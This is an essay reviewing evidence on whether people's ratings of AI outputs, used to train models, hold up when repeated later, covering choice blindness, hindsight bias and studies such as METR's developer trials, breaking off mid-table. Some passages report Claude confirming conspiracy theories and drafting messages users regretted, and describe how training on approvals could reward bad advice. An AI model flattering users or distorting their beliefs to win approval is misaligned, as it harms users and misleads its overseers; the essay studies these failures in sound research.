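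The reasoning behind this prediction also applies to approvals. Agreeing is the quickest way to finish for someone with a deadline and an AI's answer on the screen. Someone who has already answered the question will notice if the AI disagrees and have a specific point to check. But this requires people to do the task themselves. To answer a QuALITY question first, an evaluator would have to read much of the passage, which takes far longer than three minutes.

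In the team's pilot studies, many participants said they had either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. Making everyone pause would be wasted on people who ignore the AI, and the average effect could look small even if the pause helped heavy users a lot. The researchers expected that a person's over-reliance in the first half of the experiment would predict over-reliance in the second. If this holds for people who review AI work, a company could include some outputs it knows are wrong, see who approves them, and require a slower procedure only from those reviewers.

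A pause may not improve judgment much if people have nothing specific to do during it. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* asked people to answer each of five test questions within five seconds. It then showed them their first answer and made them consider it for at least ten seconds before confirming or revising it.

The typical person took 14 seconds over the second answer, only four more than the minimum, so the pause may have prompted little extra thought. The typical time rose to 41 seconds when the researchers also asked people to explain their reasoning. But the experiment is a weak test of haste, because people met the five-second deadline only about a quarter of the time. Showing people their first answer may also have encouraged them to keep it.

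### A longer first look or a later second look

A developer with six minutes of rater time per output could ask the rater for one six-minute judgment, or for a three-minute judgment now and another next week. Which is better probably depends on why raters make mistakes.

When checking takes longer than the time allowed, a longer first look is better than a second short one. An evaluator who has three minutes for a 3,700-word passage this week and three more next week will have to search for the relevant lines again, and may run out of time at the same point. If a program fails only on unusual inputs, the evaluator likewise needs uninterrupted time to think of those inputs and test them. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that a longer first look is the most likely remedy for many of the false approvals in their study, though nobody has tested it on their data.

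More time helps much less when raters are confidently wrong, because they need information instead. Most of the errors in the two-response experiments were of this kind, and people repeated them even with unlimited time. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* reports an experiment in which people answered eight questions designed to have tempting wrong answers and got an average of 2.7 right. The researchers then told them which answers were wrong and let them try again, and the average rose to 3.9. People fixed about 23% of their errors, compared with 11% to 15% in the two-response experiments, where nobody pointed out their mistakes. The questions were different, so the comparison is only approximate. But even after learning which answers were wrong, people failed to correct most of them, presumably because many didn't know how to solve the problems. In such cases, the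 developer needs to show raters the solution or use different raters.

Careless slips are a better reason to ask twice, because someone who misread a word or clicked the wrong button is unlikely to do the same thing again. The second request only has to come late enough that the person judges the output afresh instead of remembering their earlier verdict.

The case for waiting days or weeks is strongest when an answer wins approval by being persuasive. Spending longer with a well-written but misleading argument could make it more convincing, unless the rater uses the time to check its claims. After a delay, its influence may partly fade. But rereading the argument could persuade the rater again, and a rater who had doubts the first time may have forgotten them. The two-response experiments can't show whether a delay helps, because participants give their second response straight after the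 first.

Researchers have adapted the two-response design to ratings, which makes it easier to apply to AI outputs. In *Reasoning about climate change*, people rated how much they agreed with an argument from 0 to 100, first on instinct and then after as much thought as they wanted. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning* describes a similar procedure in which people give the first rating within about six seconds while holding a pattern in memory.

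A developer could compare the two ways of spending six minutes by randomly assigning raters to three groups and giving them outputs whose correctness is already known. The first group would judge each output once, after three minutes. The second would have six minutes, and the third would have three minutes, then three more a week later, without seeing its earlier verdict. The difference between the first two groups would show how many false approvals come from the time limit. If the third group's final judgments were more accurate than the second's, returning after a week would help in a way that extra time alone does not. Some of the outputs would have to be correct, because raters who only became more suspicious with time would reject more wrong answers without getting better at telling them from right ones.

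## Why people keep a first judgment, and when a second is better

Showing a rater the same output a week later helps only if the rater judges it afresh. People often don't, and the simplest reason is that they remember their first answer. In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2013), students guessed the dates of historical events and then guessed again in the same session. About 20% of their second guesses were identical to their first. Some students may have worked out the same date twice, but others probably repeated the date they remembered.

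People repeat their first judgment less closely when more time passes before the second. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analyses 1.2 million guesses from a Dutch casino chain, which for three years invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a large container. The correlation between a person's two guesses was above 0.8 when the person entered both at the same time, and about 0.5 when several weeks separated them. Players decided when to guess again, so part of the difference may come from who chose to wait.

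People who remember approving something may also have reasons to defend their decision. For example, an employee who approved a contract that the firm has since signed would have to admit a mistake to reverse the approval. People also tend to view outcomes more favorably when they cannot undo them.

### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm tested whether the act of choosing changes what people like. In his free-choice design, people rate a set of items, choose between two of them, and then rate the whole set again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's falls. Psychologists call the sum of the two changes the spread:

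spread = rise in the chosen item + fall in the rejected item

The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. Any fault in the chosen item or merit in the rejected one suggests the choice was a mistake. People can ease the discomfort by deciding the chosen item is better than they had thought. If this also happens with AI outputs, a rater who picks answer A over answer B will prefer A more strongly a week later, just because they picked it.

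Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the ratings would spread even if nobody's preferences changed. A first rating measures a preference imperfectly, and the choice then adds information about it. Suppose 100 people give answers A and B the same score. Half of them really prefer A by two points and half really prefer B by two points, but their first ratings were too noisy to show it. Each person then chooses their real favourite 80% of the time. Among those who choose A, 80% really prefer A and 20% really prefer B, so when they rate the answers again, A's average lead is

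0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points

The same is true of B among those who chose B. The chosen answer seems to have gained 1.2 points on the rejected one, even though none of the 100 people changed their preferences.

The same mistake affected an experiment with four-year-olds. Each child chose between two of three stickers they had rated equally, then between the rejected sticker and the third one. Children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, and the researchers concluded that rejecting it had made it less appealing. But once a child has chosen sticker A over B, only three rankings are possible (ABC, ACB and CAB), and the third sticker, C, comes before B in two of them. Children with fixed preferences would therefore take the rejected sticker about a third of the time.

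To measure the problem, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Every student also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, half of them between the two rankings and half after the second. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the first group. They moved apart by 1.75 places in the second, even though those students hadn't yet made the choice or known they would have to. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, but with 40 students in each, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.8 places, so the result doesn't rule out a sizeable effect of choosing.

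Other researchers have since used designs that remove this artefact. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, a 2021 meta-analysis of such experiments by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, found that choosing still changed preferences. So choosing probably does strengthen a preference, but by less than the traditional experiments suggested. The artefact also affects repeated ratings of AI outputs. If raters score two answers, choose one, and score both again a week later, the chosen answer's lead will tend to grow even if their opinions haven't changed.

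### Defending a choice one didn't make

Another way around Chen and Risen's objection is to deceive people about what they chose. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked the person to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had never made. The researchers called this choice blindness. When researchers secretly altered the moral and political opinions people had given, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

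A later experiment found that people who had accepted a swapped face as their own choice tended to pick that face when they saw the same pair again. Their original choice had shown a preference for the other face, so the artefact would have made them more likely to pick the other one. Believing they had chosen a face seems to have made them like it more.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested choice blindness on the kind of comparison developers use for RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of short AI answers and picked the better one from each. After half of the choices, a new page showed the answer they had picked, with a question about why it was better. For four pairs per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead.

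Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%). One participant had picked an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

People probably noticed more than 9% of the swaps, because a swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the displayed answer was not the one they had selected. Eleven people did this at least once, and nine more described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. Some may have assumed the website had a fault and carried on. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice instead of the answer on the screen, so they may have remembered the choice without realizing anything was wrong.

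Many of the pairs may also have been close calls. Participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This would fit Ghafouri and colleagues' argument that raters often have no settled preference to report. People would presumably notice more swaps if one answer were plainly better.

The experiment shows that asking people to confirm an approval is a poor test of it, though not that the original choices were wrong, since Wu made the swaps afterwards. If people will defend an answer they rejected, they will surely defend one they picked. A company could show employees their past approvals every month, ask whether they still agree, and get a very low reversal rate without anyone reconsidering the outputs. A second rating is informative only if the rater sees both answers again without seeing the earlier verdict.

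Using language models as raters doesn't avoid the problem. Wu had 15 models choose between answers and then told them, falsely, that they had chosen the other one. Nine of them almost never accepted this, because their original choice was still in the conversation. But when Wu described a model's choice correctly and said the other answer was much better, the typical model agreed about 91% of the time.

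### Two guesses from one person

Even a fresh second judgment isn't necessarily more accurate than the first. The clearest evidence comes from questions with known answers. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked for a second, different guess either immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 611 psychology students and also published the original study's errors. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared distance between a guess and the truth.

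| Study and wait | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Reduction from first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 555 | 638 | 508 | 8.5% |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 17.5% |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 589 | 615 | 541 | 8.1% |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 9.7% |

The second guess was worse than the first in every row, but the average of the two was better than either. Second guesses were also worse in a reader survey described in Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, where readers' estimates of a distance were off by 918 km on average the first time and 967 km the second.

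Averaging two guesses helps when their errors fall on opposite sides of the truth and partly cancel. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, give an example in which the true value is 100. Guesses of 110 and 120 are off by 10 and 20, and their average, 115, is off by 15, which is no better than picking one of the two at random. If the second guess is 80 instead, it is still off by 20, but the average is 95, which is off by only 5.

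More generally, suppose both guesses have a mean squared error of V, and c measures how closely their errors match, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Then

mean squared error of the average = V × (1 + c) / 2

If c is 1, averaging does not reduce the error. If c is 0.8, the error falls by 10%, and if c is 0.5, it falls by 25%. A delay should therefore help if it makes people forget their first answer and think of different facts.

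We can calculate c from the figures in the table, after allowing for the different sizes of the two errors. In Vul and Pashler's experiment, it was about 0.71 when the second guess was immediate and 0.55 after three weeks. In the replication, it was 0.80 and 0.69. So the errors matched less closely after a delay in both studies. But in the replication, the delayed second guesses were also 14% worse than the first ones, compared with 4% for the immediate ones, which cancelled most of the benefit of a lower c. Steegen and colleagues found that averaging improved on the first guess by about the same amount with or without the delay.

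The instructions may partly explain the poor second guesses, because people who had already given their best guess had to change it. The casino visitors were free to repeat their first guess, and their second guesses were more accurate, perhaps because they had talked to other people or thought of a better way to count. Averaging their two guesses reduced the error by 16% to 18% when they entered both at once, and by about 30% when the guesses were more than five weeks apart. This is the largest body of evidence that a delay helps, although nobody assigned the delays at random.

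The casino data also show the limits of asking the same person again. After removing the effect of learning, Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one player would be only about as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.5 players. Each player tended to guess consistently too high or too low, and these biases varied about twice as much from player to player as a single player's guesses did from one occasion to the next. Averaging a player's guesses reduces the errors that change between occasions, but not the player's bias. When the guesses were more than six days apart, the average was still equivalent to only about 1.7 players.

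A developer who can collect one more judgment of an output should usually get it from a different person if the output is either right or wrong, as with a calculation or a piece of code. Asking the same user again makes sense when the aim is to learn what that user wants, because another person's opinion can't replace theirs.

When a person has learned nothing new between the two ratings, these results suggest averaging them instead of replacing the first with the second, unless the developer picked the outputs for their high first scores. Averaging doesn't correct the ratings of a shopper who never discovers the chatbot's mistake, because both ratings contain the same error (c is 1).

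### Assuming the first answer was wrong

If people make the same error twice because they think of the same facts, it might help to make them think of different ones. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students to estimate the dates of 40 historical events twice. Half the students simply estimated again. The other half saw their first estimates and were told to assume that each was "off the mark", think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate.

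Averaging a student's two estimates reduced the error by 0.3% when the student simply estimated again, and by 4.1% when the student followed the instruction. Averaging one student's estimate with another student's reduced it by 7.1%. The instruction worked by producing more pairs of estimates on opposite sides of the true date (13.6% of pairs, compared with 7.9% without it). But it made about a quarter of the students who followed it less accurate.

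White and Antonakis disputed the advantage. Students who followed the instruction almost never repeated an estimate, while the others did so 20% of the time, and repeating an estimate makes the gain from averaging exactly zero. White and Antonakis found no difference between the groups on a measure of accuracy that did not depend on the number of repeats. Herzog and Hertwig replied, accepting that the result depends on the measure but arguing that the instruction is meant to move people off their first answer, so the measure should count that effect. This defence is reasonable if people would otherwise repeat an estimate out of habit, but making them change it achieves little if they repeat it because they have nothing better to offer.

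The technique can also make estimates worse when the right answer is near the end of a scale. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'* describes an experiment in which people estimated the percentage of American adults who own a cell phone, which was 95%. When asked to make a second guess from the viewpoint of someone who disagreed with them, many moved a long way down the scale, and their averages got worse. The same could happen with ratings of AI outputs, which often lie near the end of a scale, because a rater who has to imagine being wrong about an answer that deserves five stars can only lower the rating.

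Studies of multiple-choice exams have generally found that students change more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, although many students believe they should stick with their first answer. The two-response experiments found the same pattern on tricky reasoning problems. But students change only the answers they have come to doubt, so these results don't show that they would gain by changing the rest. The evidence supports letting raters revise a judgment when they want to, but it doesn't support telling them all to reconsider.

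### When giving reasons makes a judgment worse

Asking people to explain their approval may not make it more considered, because people often don't know why they like something. In a 1977 paper that Wu cites, Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and they talked instead about differences in quality that did not exist.

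Inventing a reason for a preference is harmless if the preference doesn't change, but sometimes people adopt the opinion that their reasons imply. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) had 43 students rate five posters and choose one to take home. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Before rating the posters, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans.

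Of the students who had not analysed their reasons, 95% chose a painting, compared with 64% of those who had. Both groups initially liked their chosen posters about equally. About three and a half weeks later, a researcher phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a standardized index of the answers, the students who had analysed their reasons averaged −0.26 and the others 0.26.

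Wilson and colleagues think the students wrote down whatever was easiest to put into words. It is easier to say why a cat is funny than why a Monet is beautiful, and students did list about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them. On this account, the reasons faded over the following weeks, the students' usual tastes returned, and some of them no longer much liked their poster.

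A simpler explanation is that people tire of jokes faster than of paintings. That would not explain why, among students who chose a painting, those who had analysed their reasons were also less satisfied than those who had not (−0.10 compared with 0.23). But the students put themselves in these groups by choosing a painting, and the difference could be chance.

No direct replication of the satisfaction result seems to have appeared, so the direct evidence comes from 40 students reached by telephone. Other support comes mostly from related work by the same researchers. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports that students who analysed why they liked various strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who didn't. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons were less likely to choose college courses that earlier students had rated highly. Wilson and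 colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree with experts about jam, which is partly why they went on to measure people's own later satisfaction.

This evidence is too thin to show that reflection usually harms judgment, but it does make a blanket requirement for written reasons look unwise. Wu suggests making preference labels more reliable by having raters state explicit criteria before they choose. This could help when the qualities that matter are easy to describe, such as whether a program runs or a summary leaves out a key figure. Wilson and colleagues make a similar point about can openers, which people like for reasons they can easily give. Stating criteria first could do harm when people judge the humour of a story or the tone of a condolence letter, because raters might choose the answer with the most features to list over the one they would rather have received.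 The poster study found the largest effects among students who had taken few art courses, so experts may be at less risk.

In this study, extra thought changed the first judgment, and the wait seems to have undone the change. If a rater has to justify an approval when giving it, a second rating some weeks later, made without seeing the justification, could show whether giving reasons had distorted the first rating.

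### Hindsight and luck

Knowing the outcome is what makes a hindsight rating valuable, but it also makes it difficult to judge fairly what came before.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. In experiments in the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure historical conflict and judge how likely each possible ending had been. People who knew the ending gave it a higher probability than people who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Similarly, the shopper who has unpacked a 4K television may feel that the chatbot's answer always looked doubtful.

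The bias also distorts people's memories of their own earlier estimates. Herzog and Hertwig point out in their reply that this can happen only when people reconstruct an estimate, not when they recall it exactly. A company that wants to know how opinions changed should therefore use the ratings it recorded at the time instead of asking people what they used to think.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. In a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people rated a doctor's decision to operate as worse if the patient died than if the patient recovered, even though the risks beforehand were the same. A buyer makes the same mistake by marking down sound advice about which television to buy because the television arrived faulty.

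Such bad luck can easily mislead a developer who has only a few ratings. Suppose one chatbot's advice works out 90% of the time and another's 70%. If one user follows each chatbot's advice, there is a 27% chance that only the better advice works out and a 7% chance that only the worse advice does. In the remaining 66% of cases, both work out or both fail, so the results don't show which chatbot is better. With hundreds of users, the better chatbot will almost certainly have the higher success rate.

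Collecting more ratings doesn't help, though, when bad outcomes are rare and severe. Suppose a chatbot advises travellers to skip an insurance policy that costs £40, and one uninsured traveller in 100 ends up with a hospital bill of £10,000. Following the advice costs £100 on average, so the policy is worth buying for most people. But 99 in 100 uninsured travellers come home £40 better off and approve of the advice, while most of those who bought the policy may feel they wasted their money. If the developer trains on these approvals, the model will learn to advise against insurance. To avoid this, the developer could show raters what happened to all 100 travellers, including the £10,000 bill, before asking whether the advice was good.

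## Studies in which people rated AI outputs again later

When people re-rate an AI output without learning anything new, they often contradict themselves, but their average score may barely change, as in the Duke study of research ideas. Other studies have compared judgments of AI outputs before and after people used them, checked them or saw the results. These studies come closer to testing whether approvals survive in practice, though they differ in who gave the second judgment and what that person had learned.

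### Chatbot conversations, two days later

Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested their browser extension, BITE, for two weeks with eight people, most of them students who used chatbots every day. When a conversation fell into one of nine categories, such as homework or travel, a pop-up prompted the user to rate it on five-point scales for qualities such as relevance and trustworthiness.

The second rating depended on email. If the user opened a Gmail message in the same category that shared enough vocabulary with the conversation, BITE displayed the original question and answer again, along with a summary of what the user had done since. It then asked whether the user would now rate the conversation any differently. To measure the shared vocabulary, Gebreegziabher and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity:

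similarity = different words found in both texts / different words found in either text

An email and a conversation could match only if their similarity exceeded 0.5, so an email with 150 different words could never match a conversation with 300 or more, even if the conversation contained every word in the email. This rule probably favoured short conversations and emails that repeated the chatbot's text.

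BITE recorded 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework or assignments. Participants rated 71 conversations both times, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality | Ratings that changed | Went up | Went down | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | Above 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | Above 0.1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

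Trust was the only quality with a statistically significant change. Relevance changed most often, and a third of those changes were improvements.

The p-values look weak for such lopsided counts. If 29 independent clarity ratings had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 29 moving the same way would be about one in 270 million. But the researchers used a Wilcoxon test, whose usual approximation gives exactly 0.068 when four people's scores fall and nobody's rise. So they probably compared each person's average instead of treating every rating as independent. That would be the right choice, because one person's ratings tend to move together, but the clarity result would then come from only four people.

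The trust result is also weak evidence. If nothing had really changed, five independent tests would still have about a 21% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.045 or lower.

Ordinary inconsistency in people's ratings could also produce some of the pattern. If people first rated nearly every answer as perfectly clear and completely harmless, random changes to those ratings could only lower the clarity score and raise the harmfulness score. BITE had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the change would have happened anyway. Asking people whether they would rate something differently may also encourage them to change their ratings.

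The counts include any change in rating, even from five to four, so they don't measure how often people reversed their approval. Trust fell by 0.38 points on average. If most first ratings were high, most approvals probably survived.

The interviews help explain why people changed their ratings. An estate agent had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy, relying on ChatGPT's description of it. A colleague replied that the policy no longer existed, and the estate agent confirmed this elsewhere and lowered the rating. Another participant discussed a school project with a chatbot, then read several papers and raised the answer's scores for relevance and accuracy.

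Some people also judged different parts of an answer differently. One participant used a chatbot's travel itinerary to find attractions and hotels, but changed the schedule and looked up prices elsewhere. A single score for the whole conversation would not show this. Another participant said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how readily chatbots agree with people, so taking part in the study may have lowered some ratings.

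### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Experts' ratings of research ideas changed much more after other people carried the ideas out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, started with ideas for research on language models that experts had scored in an earlier study. Some came from human researchers and others from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Forty-three researchers each chose a topic and received a random idea from it; 19 got a human idea and 24 got an AI one. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and wrote a short paper on the results. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers without knowing who or what had produced the ideas.

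The table gives average scores from 1 to 10.

| Score | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Change | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

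All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas were rated higher than the human ideas at first and lower later, though the final difference could be due to chance. If 5 were the cutoff for approval, the average AI idea would have gone from approved to rejected.

The human ideas serve as a comparison group. Their overall score fell by 0.63 points, perhaps because reviewers are stricter with a finished paper than with a proposal. The AI ideas' score fell by about 1.35 points more. Regression to the mean probably explains little of this difference, since Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random instead of picking those with the highest scores.

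The reviewers' comments suggest that new information caused most of the drop. Before anyone had run the experiments, reviewers often scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that success was "pretty hard to predict". After the experiments, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, or that it needed too much computing power. They also noticed missing comparisons, which the earlier reviewers had rarely mentioned.

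Some of the completed projects differed slightly from the ideas the first reviewers had approved. Six of the AI ideas called for human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. The planned human evaluation had been a major reason one idea scored high on excitement. Excluding all six ideas did not change the main result.

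The first scores also poorly predicted which ideas would do well. An idea's first and later scores were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI ideas' excitement scores were negatively correlated. With only 24 AI ideas, the negative correlation may be chance, but the results still give little reason to choose proposals by their excitement scores in the hope of getting exciting papers.

Si and colleagues compared each idea's average scores between two rounds of expert review, so the study doesn't show how individual experts changed their minds. They recruited reviewers separately for each round, though some people took part in both. A person who had approved an idea might have defended it more stubbornly than a new reviewer would. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind current models, so the size of the drop may be out of date, but proposals from any model are hard to judge before anyone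 has tried them.

### Users who acted on what Claude told them

People who ask chatbots for personal advice sometimes return to the same conversation after acting on it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used such conversations to study what they call disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs become less accurate, their value judgments stop reflecting their own values, or their actions go against those values. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

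To study ratings, the researchers sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a conspiracy theory, declare someone's partner "toxic", or write a complete breakup message for a user to send.

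Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. But the share was well below average where the classifier found signs that users' actions or value judgments had actually been distorted. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many then returned with remarks such as "it wasn't me" or "I regretted it instantly".

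No user is known to have reversed a rating, although Anthropic's summary of the research says the favourable pattern "reversed" in these cases. The low and high ratings came from different conversations, and often from different people. The researchers don't know how long users waited before returning.

The ratings are low partly because signs of regret often helped the classifier identify the cases. Suppose 100 people send a message that a chatbot wrote. Eighty are satisfied and never mention it again, and 20 come back to complain. A classifier that recognizes harm mainly from complaints will find those 20, nearly all of whom will have given a thumbs down. The true rate of regret is 20%, but it looks close to 100% among the conversations the classifier finds. Sharma and colleagues also attribute the lower ratings to the expressions of regret.

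The exception was users who seemed to have adopted a false belief, and sometimes to have acted on it. They still gave more thumbs up than average. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had encouraged, and most expressed continued belief, not regret. Like the shopper who never checks the television's resolution, those who acted on an answer had not learned from doing so that it was wrong.

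These conversations are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and about one in 6,000 had severe potential to distort the user's actions. People also choose whether to leave a rating, and may do so mainly when an answer is unusually good or bad.

High ratings for such conversations do not necessarily make a model produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues took 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. For each prompt, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers chose the best of up to 32 answers. The share of disempowering answers changed little when the reward model had more answers to choose from.

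In a trial at the UK government's AI Security Institute, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Everyone rated the conversation straight afterwards. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later, so the follow-up was not limited to people who return.

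By then, 75.6% of the people who had sought advice said they had followed it. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had only chatted about hobbies, which suggests that people counted even casual suggestions as advice. Those who had sought advice had no greater lasting well-being than the control group.

Following advice is not the same as approving of it a second time. But people who felt better after a few weeks could easily have credited the advice, since they couldn't know that the control group, who had talked about hobbies, felt just as well. Luettgau and colleagues knew this only because they could compare the two groups.

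### Developers who still thought AI had saved them time

Even people who have plenty of experience with a tool and a record of the results can misjudge it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, chance decided whether they could use AI tools. The researchers defined the effect of AI as

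S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

Experience therefore reduced the developers' 43-point error by only 4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect ran from 2% to 39% longer, so even its lower end contradicts the developers' later estimate. The measured times came from the developers' own reports for each task.

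A developer who finishes a task with AI learns how long it took, but not how long it would have taken without AI. Finding out whether AI saves time requires comparing averages over many tasks, which people rarely do in their heads. Working with AI may also feel easier, and people could naturally mistake less effort for less time.

The developers were judging AI's overall effect on their work, not approving a particular output. A developer who overestimates the time saved may still be right that the code works. In these projects, other developers usually reviewed the code before accepting it, so bad code would have been more likely to be noticed than lost time.

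The slowdown is specific to the tools of early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, and it reported the results in February 2026. With AI, the ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval for the change: −38% to +9%), and 47 new developers took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

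METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were often missing from the data. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, also discouraged people. METR considers the new figures very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up.

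The tools may have improved enough that developers are now right to think AI makes them faster, but this would not show that developers had become better at judging their speed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more valuable their work was because of AI. The median answer was 2 times for March 2026 and 1.3 times for March 2025, which respondents estimated in retrospect. The 2025 estimate doesn't necessarily contradict the trial, because the survey involved different people and asked about the value of their work rather than their speed.

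METR has other reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as people reported, though. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had given at least two estimates that value had grown tenfold or more. It could see the finished work of only two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

### Second ratings that changed for other reasons

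Without a comparison group, a fall in ratings can be mistaken for disappointment with AI. In *Bloom* (2025), people used an exercise-coaching app either with or without a language model, and rated its advice near the beginning and at the end. The average rating for how actionable the advice was fell from 4.81 to 4.42 with the language model, and fell further without it, from 4.71 to 4.07.

Ratings of how personalized the advice was fell from 4.58 to 4.23 with the language model and rose from 3.82 to 4.00 without it, so the AI version lost some of its early advantage on this measure. The second ratings probably reflected all the advice people had received by then, not only the advice they had rated first.

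Learning how an output was produced can also change how people rate it. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), participants ranked health messages from 1 (best) to 10, learned how the researchers had produced each one, and ranked them again. Messages from a language model working alone worsened from an average rank of 3.49 to 4.12. Those from a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error what kind of message suits each person, improved from 7.23 to 6.64. Participants' explanations suggested that they expected more from methods that seemed sophisticated.

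The language model's messages were still well ahead in the second ranking, and nobody had learned whether the messages worked any better or worse. If people ranked less carefully the second time, that would also have pulled both averages towards the middle of the scale.

Changing the question can have a similar effect without any delay. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), users chose between a chatbot's original answers and answers from a version retrained with direct preference optimization. They favoured the original answers when asked only for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained model's answers significantly more often, although not clearly more than half the time.

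Studies of repeated chatbot use disagree on whether people's responses become more or less favorable over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot slightly more useful with each session and became slightly more willing to take its advice. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), AI models that tried to form a relationship with the user lifted people's mood more than models that avoided this, but the benefit shrank over the sessions. Every session involved a new conversation, so neither result shows whether people would stand by their first ratings.

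### Comparing the studies

The table lists the studies that compared judgments or asked people later about an earlier conversation.

| Study | Same person, same output? | Delay | What people had learned | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
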